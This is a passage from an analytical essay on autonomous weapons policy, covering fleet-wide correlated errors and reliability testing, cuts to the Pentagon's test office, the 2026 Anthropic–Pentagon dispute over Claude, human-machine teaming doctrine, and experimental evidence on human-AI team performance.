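If 1,000 soldiers each make one targeting decision a day and get one in a hundred wrong, they make about ten mistakes a day, in different places and for different reasons. A fleet of 1,000 drones with identical software might make no mistakes except in wet snow, when the software identifies every farm tractor as an armoured vehicle. If wet snow falls one day in a hundred and each drone meets one tractor that day, the drones make 1,000 mistakes in a hundred days, about as many as the soldiers, but they make them all in one day, possibly before anyone has worked out what is wrong.

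The two groups have the same average error rate, so comparing averages would miss the difference. An enemy who finds the fault can also exploit it without waiting for snow, if paint or netting has the same effect.

Identical software lets engineers correct every drone with one update, while an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. But a bad update also reaches every drone. A military can limit the damage by fielding drones in small batches, installing different recognisers on different drones, and studying near misses.

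### Why distinction is easier than proportionality

Much of distinction is recognising what an object is. People can check afterwards whether an object was a tank, so engineers can label examples and count errors. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, suggests starting with the settings where recognition is easiest and moving to harder ones only after learning from experience. It notes that civilians are rare or easy to identify under water and in air defence, and that missiles, combat aircraft and armoured vehicles look unlike most civilian objects.

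Recognition does not settle every question of distinction, because a person's legal status is not always visible. A camera may detect a man with a rifle without showing whether he is trying to surrender. But people often agree afterwards about the right answer even in such cases, so engineers can measure a system's accuracy against it.

To judge proportionality, an attacker has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. American planners already use software to estimate civilian harm in minutes, which once took hours or days. But the estimates can leave out important effects. When the US-led coalition bombed a bridge over the Euphrates at Raqqa, Syria, nobody reported civilian deaths, but the bridge carried the city's main water pipe, and CNA cites an estimate that 200,000 people lost safe water. Better software might have warned the planners about the pipe.

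Judging the military advantage of a strike is much harder to automate, because it depends on the commander's plan and on what else is happening in the battle. Destroying a tank that is about to break through a defensive line may justify some risk to a family sheltering nearby, while destroying one that has broken down far behind the front may justify almost none. The two tanks can look identical on a drone's camera. There is also no common unit for comparing a civilian's death with a military gain. Experienced officers and lawyers can disagree about the same strike, so engineers have no agreed set of right answers for training software.

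An officer can avoid part of this problem by judging proportionality before launch, for example by forbidding the drone to attack whenever it detects a civilian within 100 metres. The drone then has to recognise civilians rather than judge proportionality itself, but it will forgo some lawful attacks. This works only if the drone can detect civilians, including those inside buildings, and if the targets remain worth attacking while it flies.

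The legal argument for delay is therefore strong for a drone that searches a town but weak for a weapon that hunts submarines in deep water, so it does not support a single policy for all autonomous weapons.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose an army wants to show that a drone attacks the wrong thing less than once in 1,000 engagements. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want to rule out any failure rate that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Getting the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

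Even a good weapon will often need more than 3,000 trials to demonstrate the required reliability. A drone that fails once in 2,000 engagements is twice as reliable as the army requires, yet it has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the army needs about 4,700 trials in total to show the required reliability with the same confidence.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one video of one tank provide little more evidence than a single trial. The result applies only to the conditions the testers tried. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 separately for desert and farmland, by day and by night, in clear weather and in rain, with and without decoys, they need about 48,000 clean trials across 16 combinations. They could instead mix the conditions and measure an average rate, but an enemy that knows which conditions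 confuse the drone will try to fight in those.

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator contains only the weather and tricks that its programmers thought to include. After a software update, testers have to decide which earlier trials are still valid. CNA expected traditional testing to be unsuitable for systems that change and adapt over time.

A lower standard takes fewer trials to meet. If soldiers wrongly kill four civilians in every hundred strikes, about 75 trials without a wrongful death are enough to show that a machine's rate is lower under the tested conditions. An army that says its weapons are not reliable enough should therefore name the failure rate it would accept. Otherwise nobody can estimate how long the wait will last, and the army can always ask for more trials or decide that it has tested enough.

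### Who checks the Pentagon's tests

The American armed services test their own weapons. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the weapons work in combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, according to a letter from lawmakers published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

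In May 2025, Hegseth limited the Pentagon's operational testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. Before the order, it had 94 staff, including 82 civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth (2025) wrote in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work there, which the law did not require and which slowed the delivery of the best systems to the troops.

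GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, counts authorised civilian positions rather than people. These fell from 89 to 30 within a month and were back up to 45 by January 2026. The lawmakers' letter gives a higher starting figure of 126. The office also cut the number of weapon programmes on its oversight list from 265 to 173.

GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the office with less capacity for oversight. Staff said that they now had more programmes each, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented flaws. They also worried that the services might avoid some tests by using a purchasing route meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on that route. A service that wants autonomous drones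 quickly has an obvious reason to choose that route.

Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would make more cuts, reducing the office's budget by two-thirds. Yet the Senate's draft defense bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected, and a law for fiscal 2026 already requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. According to the lawmakers, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website by the end of July 2026, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether its oversight has suffered.

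With fewer people to check the evidence, the Pentagon will have to wait longer or accept weaker proof that autonomous weapons are safe. None of this shows that any particular weapon is unsafe.

### The case against waiting

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" (2010) that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do, though he did not claim that they would be perfect. His main reason was that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching person is a threat may shoot out of fear, whereas a robot can wait because the army would lose only a machine if it waited too long.

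Arkin added that robots do not act from anger or revenge, and that they may combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. They need not ignore evidence that contradicts their expectations, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did under stress. A robot could also record the conduct of the soldiers around it, which might deter crimes. Arkin's proposed design included an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against legal rules and block any that broke them.

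Soldiers' conduct and target identification could be better. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war, 17 percent of American casualties came from friendly fire.

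CNA's findings also suggest that better machines alone may not solve this. Remotely piloted drones had good cameras and precise weapons, and their crews were in no danger, so they had several of the advantages that Arkin expected of robots. Yet for a time in Afghanistan they caused incidents with civilian casualties at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. CNA blamed the way forces used them, including a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. An autonomous drone that receives its search area from the same organisation could have the same problems.

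Arkin's point about self-protection also applies to remotely controlled weapons, since an operator far from the fighting can let the enemy shoot first at little personal risk. In 2013 Arkin backed a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could meet international standards, but he opposed a permanent ban because it would give up their possible benefits.

The American government made a broader case to the CCW. United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

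- munitions that destroy or disarm themselves, such as anti-aircraft shells that break up before they can fall on people;
- software that searches hours of surveillance video and helps commanders notice civilians;
- better forecasts of a strike's effects, which help planners choose the weapon, the aim point and the angle of attack;
- automatic identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets, which makes weapons more accurate and allows smaller warheads;
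- robots and sensors that give troops under fire more time, so that they need not shoot back at once.

The United States concluded that governments should encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. Its *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) proposed that the Geneva talks catalogue examples of the same five benefits. If the benefits are real, delay leads to more deaths, though the 2018 paper does not state this outright. CNA adds that the rule on precautions might even require a state to use its autonomous weapons if they proved safer.

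This is a serious argument, but most of the American examples involve technology that hardly anyone proposes to delay. Video analysis is not a weapon. A missile that homes in on the aircraft its operator chose is semi-autonomous, and a gun that shoots down mortar shells to protect a base is exempt from the Pentagon's senior review. The most relevant example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions with sensors for finding tanks and other armoured vehicles. It is probably safer for civilians than a bomb that scatters unguided explosives over the same area. That is some evidence for autonomous attacks on armour, but little evidence about drones that search for infantry in a village.

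The argument also depends on the new weapon being safer, and the army has to find out whether it is. If the weapon is worse, waiting saves lives. People who worry about the harm from delay therefore have as much reason as anyone to want a large testing office, since good tests are the quickest way to get a safer weapon into service without fielding a more dangerous one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

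In 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon that its AI model, Claude, was not ready for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept a contract that ruled out this use. Claude is a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text and can write, analyse and carry out tasks), and American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual prohibitions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

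In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive set out the company's position on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that such weapons needed oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

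The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who decides how the military could use Claude. At a meeting two days earlier, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 27 President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the department and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth went ahead with the supply chain designation.

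Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier AI model, in an autonomous weapon.

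The Pentagon has a reasonable concern about discovering in wartime that a contract forbids something its commanders consider lawful and necessary. An engine maker can warn that an engine may fail above a certain temperature, and a pilot can still decide to exceed it in an emergency. Anthropic wanted a prohibition rather than a warning. But Anthropic knew its model's weaknesses from training and testing it, and Hegseth did not dispute the company's assessment at the meeting. The department could have left the restriction in place until its own tests showed that Claude was ready, or bought a different model for the purpose.

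Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. On August 27 the federal court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government and had denied the company due process. The court also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law Hegseth had used. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers.

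On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a second law with a broader definition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation even if the company acted in good faith. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerned hostile or deceptive conduct and that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

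Neither ruling decided whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. If the September ruling stands, a supplier can still warn the Pentagon that a model is not ready for a particular use, but it risks exclusion if it trains the model to refuse.

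## Human-machine teaming as military doctrine

A military that does not trust machines to choose targets can still give them other work, such as searching, carrying, flying or calculating, and leave the rest to people. In the 2010s, American and British defence officials presented this division of labour, called human-machine teaming, as the best way to use artificial intelligence in war. They argued mainly that it would win battles. Teaming holds back autonomous weapons only if people keep choosing the targets, which the doctrine does not guarantee.

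### Teaming and human control

Teaming divides work between people and machines, while human control limits what a weapon may do without a person. A force can have either without the other. A ship's crew and its Phalanx gun work as a team even when the gun is set to fire without an order. An operator who steers an attack drone into a truck by hand has full control of the weapon, but the drone does too little of the work for the two to count as a team.

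A government can keep a promise to invest in human-machine teaming and still field weapons that select their own targets, because the usual definitions of teaming do not specify who decides to fire. The Atlantic Council (2023) applies the term both to operators working with semi-autonomous machines and to people working with AI software that has no physical form. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense who did most to promote the idea, distinguished *collaboration*, in which a computer helps a person make better decisions, from *combat teaming*, in which crewed and uncrewed platforms fight together, according to DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016).

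### The Third Offset Strategy

Robert Work promoted teaming from 2014 to 2016 as the centre of what the Pentagon called its Third Offset Strategy. An offset strategy tries to cancel an enemy's advantage with better technology and new ways of fighting, instead of matching the size of its forces. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, described two earlier ones. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger armies, but the threat lost credibility once the Soviets had a comparable nuclear arsenal. From the 1970s it developed conventional weapons that almost never missed. The United States demonstrated such weapons in 1977, and within five years the head of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that they could stop a Soviet offensive as effectively as battlefield nuclear weapons.

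By 2015 Russia and China were close to matching the United States in guided weapons. Work saw three problems for American forces. They would have to cross an ocean into a region where the enemy's missiles were as numerous, accurate and long-ranged as their own, then fight an enemy with equally advanced weapons, and do all of it under cyberattack and jamming. In eastern Ukraine, where the fighting gave a preview of such a war, Ukrainian commanders told the Americans that artillery hit them within minutes of their switching on their radios.

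After 18 months of studies, the Pentagon settled on five building blocks:

1. *Learning machines*, which would spot warning signs in large amounts of intelligence and respond to missiles, jamming and cyberattacks faster than people can.
2. *Human-machine collaboration*, as in the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which turns data from all around the aircraft into a picture the pilot can use.
3. *Assisted human operations*, such as wearable electronics and perhaps exoskeletons for soldiers.
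4. *Human-machine combat teaming*, as when the Army's Apache helicopter works with the Gray Eagle drone.
5. *Networked weapons* that keep working under jamming and cyberattack.

Reports describe the fifth block differently. MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy* lists semi-autonomous weapons, while ExecutiveGov, summarising a speech Work had given a month earlier, lists autonomous ones. In the December 2015 speech, Work introduced the block as "network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons" and a few minutes later, when listing all five, called it "autonomous weapons".

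His examples fit the longer phrase, so "autonomous weapons" was probably shorthand for it. One was an existing guided bomb that engineers were modifying to work without GPS, which changes how the bomb navigates but not who picks the target. In another, seven missiles attack a group of ships, and one flies high to observe the defences and report back so that the commander can adjust the next salvo. Commanders choose the ships before launch, so the missiles would be semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

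Work wanted some machines to fire by themselves, but he put them in the first block. He said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except when forces are under attack at machine speed. His example was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where each incoming rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for empty ground. The 2012 directive already exempted supervised defences of this kind from senior review, so the strategy did not require looser rules.

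Work treated the five blocks as hypotheses. He expected the 2017 budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations, and he expected that larger purchases would come only after the results.

### What the chess story proved

Work's favourite example of human-machine teaming came from chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Centaur Army* (Freedberg, 2015) reports that in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary PCs beat grandmasters and supercomputers to win $20,000 in a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Chess players called such teams centaurs, after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, concluded that hybrid teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well".

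Work thought the story showed that people were America's advantage. Rivals could buy or steal the same software, since companies were developing most of it, but he thought soldiers who had grown up with technology in a democracy would use it with more initiative. He also expected authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people, to prefer full automation. When a journalist asked whether the advantage would last, Work said only that America had a marked one "as we start". Breaking Defense questioned the link with democracy, pointing out that Imperial Germany's stormtroopers and Nazi Germany's tank units gave junior leaders more freedom than the French and British armies did.

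The tournament is poor evidence for Work's claim about people. The grandmasters lost to amateurs who were much weaker at chess. Kasparov's explanation was that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone", and also to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. If that holds in war, the advantage goes to the force with the best methods for working with software, and a rival can study and copy those methods.

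The result did not last either. Chess programs became so strong that a human partner now only gets in the way, as Paul Scharre, the analyst who brought the centaur into military debate, acknowledged in a 2023 podcast whose transcript the U.S. Air Force published. Chess deserves little weight as evidence about military teams, but anyone who counted it in their favor in 2015 should count its later history against them. Chess players see the whole board and agree on the rules, whereas an enemy in war can jam the other side's systems or disguise a military vehicle as an ambulance.

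### Britain's concept note

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its own version in *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18), published in May 2018 and meant to guide what the armed forces develop up to about 2035. Its central claim, close to Work's, is that advantage will go to the force with the most effective teams, not necessarily the one with the newest algorithm.

The ministry's rule of thumb was that machines suit tasks that people can reduce to clear rules and measurements, however hard those tasks are for a person. Accounting is therefore easier to automate than waiting on tables. People are better at reading a situation and adapting to unfamiliar ones. An assault on a building would therefore be among the last jobs to go to machines, because soldiers must climb, open doors and move debris while working out whether the figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who picked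 it up. The ministry also warned that automating whatever is possible and leaving people the rest produces forces that are cheap but fragile.

Its main practical proposal was *variable autonomy*. Operators would turn automation up for low-risk tasks and down when something needed their judgment, because people can attend to very little at once. In British trials in 2016, operators coped with up to four or five machines if none needed close attention. Other trials found that one person could control 80 or more drones if the swarm behaved like a single object. Deciding how much risk to accept would "remain a human responsibility", although the ministry expected machines to dominate in simple areas that contained only combatants.

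The note repeats Britain's assurance that it did not operate or plan to develop lethal autonomous weapons, and adds that Phalanx is "very highly automated". A few pages earlier, it says that some highly automated weapons might comply with the law of armed conflict better than others, and that a state might then find it difficult to justify not using them. The two statements are compatible because the ministry still used its narrow 2017 definition of autonomy. Britain might therefore one day feel obliged to use a weapon of the kind it seemed to have renounced.

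Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed some flexibility in the note, where an annex treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The ministry was still wary of writing definitions into law. It cited Nevada, where legislators repealed a law defining an autonomous car as one in which AI replaces human decisions, after finding that it restricted sales of ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems. This example shows that a careless definition can do harm, but it hardly justifies keeping a definition that fits no existing weapon.

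The UK Ministry of Defence also anticipated two ways its doctrine could fail. Software might filter information until the operator had only one reasonable choice, leaving "the illusion of a human made decision". The whole analysis also assumed narrow AI, which does particular tasks well, and its conclusions would no longer be valid if machines approached the full range of human mental abilities. The preface gives no test for recognising when that has happened.

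### Three teams in 2026

In the simplest division of labour, software proposes an action and a person approves it. C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, can engage targets without supervision. But military doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces, according to Sparrow and Henschke's *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). By October 2026 the Army had tried the same division at Fort Bragg, in an experiment called Project Sandhills 2.0. Soldiers tested a counter-drone turret that needed human authorisation to act, along with swarms, autonomous trucks and mine-clearing robots, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). The turret was still experimental, whereas American planners used targeting software in the war with Iran.

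In the air, a pilot directs uncrewed aircraft. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that will fly beside crewed fighters, carry extra sensors and weapons, and take risks that pilots would otherwise face. On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded the first production contracts, four months early, to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and to Anduril for the FQ-44A. The Air Force expects to be able to buy more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually wants about 1,000, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

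The Air Force ordered these aircraft before choosing the software that will operate them. Six companies are eligible to compete to supply the software over six years. Three of them began work immediately, and the Air Force plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force owns the software architecture, so it can move programs from one aircraft to another. That is sensible purchasing, but it also means that a later software release could change whether a person or the software selects targets, and the Air Force's label for the aircraft, "semi-autonomous", might then be wrong.

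The Army wants robots to go ahead of the infantry. In a 2023 trial at Fort Moore, Georgia, 20 soldiers and four robotic vehicles attacked a building across open ground. Robots laid a smokescreen, and vehicles with tethered drones jammed enemy signals. Small drones set camera-carrying robots on the roofs and flew through windows to map the rooms. Robot dogs then went in to look for hazards and enemy troops. The company commander, quoted in Military Times' *Robots in the ranks* (2023), said the purpose of putting armed robots in front was to avoid shedding "human blood for first contact".

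The programme that grew out of such trials, the Human Machine Integrated Formation, has fared worse than the Air Force's drones. The Army planned to field its first human-machine platoon in fiscal 2027, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. In autumn 2025 it hired AeroVironment to supply planning and control software. By December, Breaking Defense (2025) was reporting that the deal and the rest of the programme were "up in the air", and that the Army's head of acquisition would decide in 2026 which parts to keep.

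In 2026 the Army chose suppliers for robots with narrower jobs. In July it picked four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields and obstacles under fire, with an assessment due in early 2027. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) lists six more companies, picked in August, for robots that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and extend radio networks. In 2015 Work had said "shame on us" if an uncrewed system was not the first thing through a breach in ten years' time. That period ended in December 2025, seven months before the Army chose the companies to build its breaching prototypes.

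Ukraine put human-machine teaming into practice sooner because it had to. In December 2024, its forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with dozens of ground robots and small drones. The robots watched the enemy, cleared mines and fired machine guns, according to *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026).

### Scharre's false choice

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. He has argued that it is a mistake to ask whether a person or a machine should do a military task, because most tasks have some parts that suit people and others that suit machines. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) wrote that machines are faster and more precise than people but "brittle", meaning that they fail badly outside the conditions their programmers had in mind, while people cope better with ambiguity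 and surprise. When the two work together, the person can catch the machine's failures and the machine can make up for the person's slowness.

Scharre developed the argument in a 2016 article subtitled "The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation". *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes its thesis that hybrid systems can "leverage the precision and reliability of automation" while keeping the flexibility of human thinking. His model was C-RAM, in which the gun does a calculation no person could do in time, with a person there to prevent the one mistake it is likely to make. He accepted that as battles speed up, some systems may have to limit the person to vetoing shots rather than approving them, and that fully autonomous weapons may have a place too.

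The argument is convincing as advice to designers, because C-RAM is better for defending a base that friendly aircraft use than either a gun that fires only on command or a gun that nobody can stop. But the argument is about performance, so it depends on what machines can do at the time. Scharre acknowledged this in 2015, when he predicted significant limits for autonomous systems "barring major advances" in computing methods such as neural networks. Those advances came, and by 2023 he was describing his surprise that GPT-4, a language model built on a neural network, matched people on a range of mental tasks. Machines can still be brittle, as failures in target recognition show, but a commander who keeps a person in the team only for that reason would have no reason to continue if the machine became reliable.

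### Machines in charge

Sparrow and Henschke agree that people and machines will fight in teams, but they expect the machines to run many of them. They propose replacing the centaur as the image for these teams with the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body.

They start from the fact that AI is better at thinking than robots are at moving. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides which goods to ship and tells workers where to find them, and the workers do the physical work. Much of war on land and at sea has the same structure. A gun crew must tow, place and load its weapon across mud and rubble, which robots do badly, while software can already combine data from drones, satellites and radio intercepts to find and rank targets. They think military discussion has missed this because its success stories come from aircraft, which do not have to climb stairs or carry shells.

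Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output once it has proved generally reliable. A soldier whose headset marks a figure as a threat will rarely disagree, and may be wrong to do so, since the software can use sensor data the soldier cannot see. Over time, soldiers come to treat its advice as an order. Fast battles leave them less time to question it, and a military whose machines decide sooner will tend to beat one that waits for people. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, which Scharre presents as a model centaur, is already a minotaur, because the person who authorises its shots is unlikely to refuse one.

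Sparrow and Henschke find the moral case for machine commanders hard to dismiss. A machine commander might prevent friendly fire, save its own side's soldiers and help a just cause to win. But a machine that sends people to die seems to treat them as mere tools, and it cannot take part in the exchange of reasons that helps make power over free people legitimate. Sparrow and Henschke note that both objections also apply to human generals, who sometimes sacrifice soldiers' lives without explaining why. They still think something is wrong with machine command, but they add that if machines may not give soldiers orders, it is hard to see why machines may kill people.

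Scharre replied in the 2023 podcast that people choose how to use a technology, citing the very different ways China and the United States use facial recognition. He also thought that militaries would be slow to hand over tasks that define their profession, as cavalry officers were slow to accept the tank. At the time, AI took up about 1 percent of the American defence budget, despite the speeches about it. More fundamentally, he argued that some tasks should stay with people even if machines could do them better. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on how well machines perform, but it needs a moral reason for each task it reserves for people. Sparrow gave one example in the same conversation, saying that nobody should start a war because a machine chose to.

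Choosing to limit a technology is a weaker protection in war than in policing, because a government that limits facial recognition does not lose territory to one that does not. Still, when Sparrow asked people who expected AI to outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, few said they would.

The minotaur argument has two other difficulties. First, robot bodies are improving, and Ukraine's ground robots now do some of the carrying and fighting that people are supposed to do in a minotaur team. If that continues, teams may have fewer people instead of people under a machine's command. Second, as Sparrow and Henschke themselves point out, whether a team is a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary. A squad that follows software's directions is a minotaur, but the officer who gave the software its objective and can switch it off leads a larger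 team that looks like a centaur. The label matters less than whether anyone in the chain of command has the time, information and standing to refuse what the software proposes. Experiments are needed to find out how often people do refuse.

### An alternative or a route

Work's speeches support both readings of teaming. He reserved lethal decisions for people, except in defence, and described weapons that attack targets a commander has chosen. But DSIAC reported that in May 2016 he said of the strategy, "We don't have an endpoint in this."

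The technical demands of human-machine teaming lead towards greater autonomy. A drone that accompanies a pilot needs most of the technology of one that attacks alone, a point Mark Gubrud made about semi-autonomous weapons. Weapons that resist jamming have to keep working when the radio link fails and the human partner can no longer help. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote that the more a force trusts its AI, the less connectivity it will demand.

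Large swarms also add to the pressure to let machines select targets. Suppose one officer directs 80 drones and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. The officer receives eight proposals a minute and has seven and a half seconds for each, without a break. The officer could slow the attack or use fewer drones, but armies buy swarms to attack quickly and in large numbers. The more tempting options would be to approve targets in groups, and then to let the drones select them.

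Teaming was still a real alternative while software recognised targets poorly. A force that wanted the best results had to keep people in the decision, so investing in teams and holding back autonomous weapons were the same policy. They become different policies when the software improves. Sparrow suggested that the doctrine is also popular because nobody sells professionals a machine by telling them it will take over the part of the job they love. Officers who hear that robots will do the routine work and leave them in command have little reason to ask how long this will last.

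A military that wants teaming to restrain its weapons needs a separate rule about who may select targets, and that rule must apply even when the machine performs better. Directive 3000.09 is not such a rule because officials can approve exceptions, and Britain's variable autonomy lets operators give the machine more control. The US Army does not treat teaming as a substitute for autonomous weapons. On October 1, 2026, its acting secretary ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, and Military Times lists both crewed-uncrewed teaming and "autonomous fires" among the priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028.

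## Evidence on how people and machines perform together

The case for human-machine teaming rests on the claim that a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. In experiments, adding a machine usually improves on what the person could do alone, but adding a person to a machine often makes the results worse, especially when the machine was already better than the person. The evidence from war is less complete because armies rarely publish how often their reviewers reject the software's recommendations.

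### Teams against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, software alone and the two together on the same task. To combine results from different tasks, the paper expresses every difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever was better alone, the people or the software.

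Results depended on the kind of task. Teams fell 0.27 short of the better performer when participants chose among fixed options, as people do when approving or rejecting a target. When participants created something, such as a text or an image, teams came out 0.19 ahead, though that gain could be due to chance.

Whether people or the software performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the team beat them by 0.46, but when the software was better, the team did worse than the software by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same interface and equally accurate software for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. When it was identifying birds, the software was also right 73 percent of the time, but people reached 81 percent and the team 90 percent.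 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust advice about it. They did not test that explanation, but if it is right, a reviewer adds least when the software is much better than the reviewer.

In chess, too, human partners became a hindrance once the programs were much stronger. The same pattern appears with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier study in October 2026 with 420 papers, almost all of them new, on generative AI (software that produces text, images or code). Teams scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone, although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Some figures may therefore be wrong,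 but the results agree with the earlier ones.

The 2026 analysis also found that teams did better on both comparisons when people and software handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 study, software gave advice and a person made the final decision, which is also how armies usually describe their targeting software.

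These findings don't show that armies should remove the reviewer. The participants included doctors, students and people paid for small online tasks, and researchers measured things like accuracy and speed, not whether anyone could be held responsible for the result. If law or policy requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between teams and people working alone, and teams usually do better. But an army that keeps a person in the decision to improve accuracy needs to know whether the person or the machine is more accurate at that particular job.

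### Too much trust and too little

A reviewer can fail by accepting bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source was well tested.

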